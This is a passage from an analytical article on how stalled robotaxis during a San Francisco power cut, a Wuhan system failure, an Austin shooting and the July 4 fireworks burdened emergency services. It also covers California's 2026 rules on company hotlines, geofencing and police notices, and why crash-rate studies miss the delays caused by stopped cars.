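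Smith also suggests that a power cut could take down the mobile networks. Every car that needed an answer would then wait until the networks came back, however many assistants were on duty.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes by the end of January. A spike in requests from cars about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act earlier. Staff can also mark a region as having no power, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests.

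The second change, having cars ask for help less often, is probably more useful. In the model, cutting questions from one every five minutes to one every ten helps slightly more than doubling the number of assistants, and it needs no extra staff. But a car that asks less often has to be right more often without help. Waymo's best evidence that its cars can do this is that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, though it did not say how many of those crossings an assistant had confirmed.

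The alert helps only if someone acts on it quickly, because in the model the queue is nearly full after 15 minutes. Waymo also reported that it has a team of incident managers on duty 24 hours a day. The company did not think the power cut raised any safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its new rules. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that companies would test in exercises with local agencies and update as their fleets grow.

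### Why staffing for the average fails

On an ordinary day in the model, an average of 25 of the 70 assistants are busy. If each car's questions are independent of the other cars', the number busy typically varies by about five either way, and the chance of all 70 being busy at a given moment is less than one in a trillion. Under that assumption, 70 assistants seem more than enough.

That calculation fails because a power cut affects every car in the area at once. Each car then requests help six times as often, an increase that no amount of data from ordinary days would reveal. Yearly averages hide it too, since one five-hour power cut a year would raise the annual number of requests by at most 0.3%.

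The company could hire enough assistants for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. It makes more sense to limit how many questions one shared cause can produce, and to have other trained staff who can step in. Some shared causes stop the cars directly, and neither measure will help with those.

That appears to have happened in Wuhan, the Chinese city where Baidu's Apollo Go runs a large robotaxi service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and went to the scene with traffic officials and company staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reports that police confirmed the stoppage the next day and blamed a "system failure". A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were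 affected.

The police said nobody was hurt and passengers could get out safely, but GDN Online reported that some hesitated to open the doors because of heavy traffic. The investigation was still open in early April. If the fault was in a system that all the cars shared, even one assistant per car might not have got them moving.

### When someone has to come to the car

When remote staff cannot move a car, someone at the scene has to. In Austin, a police officer did. Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger near the site of a mass shooting tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it.

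Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of what followed. About 30 seconds into the recording, an officer arrived and scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff. He got in about 30 seconds later, then took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance had already looked for another route, and the police said there were no serious consequences.

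Conditions were close to ideal for a person to take over the stopped car, with only one car involved, a trained officer nearby, and Waymo staff who answered promptly. The takeover still took about a minute and a half of a police officer's time during a mass shooting. The same procedure would fail with dozens of cars and a phone line that nobody answers.

The day after the shooting, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the power cut. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymos at least 63 times, in about 4% of the recorded stops. Waymo apologised for the disruption. Its representatives accepted that the city's first responders should be free to concentrate on emergencies, and that companies had come to rely too much on them to move stopped cars.

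Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the power cut, while the city documented at least four incidents. Phone calls may have burdened emergency services more than moving the cars did. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city was also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

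Waymo had received a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to the city's filing, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

At the hearing, Waymo said it had given its hotline staff more training and now sorts problems by urgency. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

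Tow trucks are the last resort, and a citywide emergency makes them scarce too. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that several towing companies had a surge of requests from Waymo during the power cut. The manager of one San Francisco firm turned the work down because Waymo offered less than the $250 he usually charges to move an all-wheel-drive car. An operator in Los Angeles said it can take up to an hour just to find the car. The trucks also have to drive through the traffic jam that the stopped cars helped create.

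### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Six and a half months after the power cut, Waymos got stuck in San Francisco again when large crowds came to watch fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the mayor, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the cars struggled with the crowds and traffic even before the show began. By the end, he said, some had stopped in travel lanes and blocked important streets, trapping the shuttles that were taking spectators home.

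SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) blames a combination of traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars stood still so long that their batteries died. Waymo sent a roadside crew to clear some of them, and tow trucks removed others. One Waymo drove over fireworks and caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

Estimates of the number of cars vary. SlashGear gives about a dozen, KQED reports more than 30 in one parking area alone, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) says that dozens stalled. The estimates may differ partly because some count only the cars that someone had to remove.

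The improvements Waymo made after the power cut would have helped little here, because the traffic lights were working and the cars had nowhere to go. An assistant can tell a car which lane to use but cannot clear the lane or recharge the car's battery. Keeping most of the cars away would have been the most effective remedy, and it could have been planned because the date and place of the fireworks were public. The mayor asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that their cars can cope with large events. Waymo pointed to other big events it had served successfully, including World Cup matches.

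Sam Gebler, who leads the city's firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first Waymo in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". His description also fits the 23 cars on Brannan Street four months later.

After the July gridlock, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a federal law that would hold companies responsible for their emergency hotlines and for training first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). California's own rules on both had taken effect three days before the fireworks.

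### California's rules

The state legislature passed the basic requirements in 2024. The DMV added detail in the regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. The main deadlines are:

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Answer its emergency telephone line | 30 seconds |
| Answer an emergency worker who uses the voice link on the car | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency order | 2 minutes |
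| Send the DMV a notice of noncompliance from a police officer | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |
| Report cars that became immobilised | Every quarter |

The California DMV's regulation requires the person who answers to know the car's situation. Remote staff must also be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency worker move it, or move it as the worker directs. If the car has an override system for someone at the scene, police and firefighters must have access to it and be trained to use it.

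The 30-second limit would have made a large difference in December, and it should not be expensive to meet. The dispatchers' 31 calls were spread over about five hours and totaled 156 minutes, so on average only about half a line was in use, and most of that time was spent on hold. Two or three people with no other duties could have answered nearly all of those calls immediately, although police and firefighters on the street may have been calling too. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which suggests that the hotline was not well separated from the system handling those requests.

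The regulation sets no limit, however, on how long the company may take to clear the road after it answers the phone. In Austin, the officer reached Waymo's staff within about 30 seconds, but moving the car took longer.

The order to clear an area, which the rules call an emergency geofencing message, has a similar gap. An emergency official specifies the area and how long cars must stay away. The law, in FindLaw's copy, gives the company two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area", but sets no deadline for the last car to be out. The California DMV changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the law's wording after companies and others commented that its draft went further.

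California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes stricter rules. Cars already in the area must leave, no more may enter, and the agency can restrict or suspend the permits of companies that violate the rules. Geofencing works best on cars that have not yet arrived, because a car already there can't leave if it is stuck in traffic with no way out or is waiting for an assistant before it will move. During the power cut, the city sent two messages telling companies to avoid the Grant Avenue fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. Six minutes after the second, dispatchers were asking Waymo to remove the car that was blocking the street.

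Since July, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for individual violations. The officer records the time, place and licence plate, must confirm that the car was driving itself, and can ask for a priority review if the driving seemed dangerous. Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, which mainly gives the DMV a record it might otherwise never receive.

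The DMV's main power is over a company's permit. It can now reduce the company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each car, without suspending the company altogether. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", the phrase its spokesperson used in November about Waymos on freeways. These powers are better than those the DMV had in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely. For example, limiting the number of cars near a fireworks show would address the gridlock without affecting anyone across town.

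### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's strongest argument is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Two published comparisons use different kinds of evidence, and researchers at Waymo worked on both.

Kusano and colleagues (Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. They built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven, then adjusted it for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymos drive most. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is based on very few crashes, so the true reduction could be considerably smaller or larger. The adjustments are also open to dispute, because nobody knows exactly how many minor crashes go unreported.

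A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re avoids that problem by using insurance claims. Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Based on Swiss Re's records, human drivers in the same areas would have had about 26 over that distance. Claims depend on who is liable as well as who crashes, so they measure something slightly different. Since two such different methods both show a large reduction, the benchmark alone is unlikely to explain the result.

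According to the insurance figures, Waymo's cars avoid about one injury claim per million miles. According to Hubbard's figure for California in the third quarter of 2026, they stop for remote help about 4,900 times over the same distance, or about 5,200 times for each injury claim avoided. If each stop delayed other people by a total of one minute, there would be about 86 hours of delay for each claim avoided, spread over thousands of drivers. Most people would probably accept that. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different years and partly different cities, and the one-minute delay is a guess.

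Accepting more delays in return for fewer crashes looks less favourable when a few people bear most of the delay. A 40-minute wait for an ambulance can be fatal, but if a stopped car caused the wait, a study of crashes or insurance claims would not normally record it, because the car hit nobody. Such studies also do not record a fire engine that has to turn back or a bus full of people stuck behind an empty taxi. A company could halve its crash rate by making its cars stop more readily, and these studies would show the drop in crashes but not the delays.

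Blocked streets need to be counted separately, with a record of where each stop happened, how long it lasted and whether it delayed an emergency vehicle. California's quarterly reports on immobilised cars could supply part of this. The state's Public Utilities Commission already collects detailed data on stops, but in February 2026 San Francisco still could not see it because Waymo claimed it was confidential.
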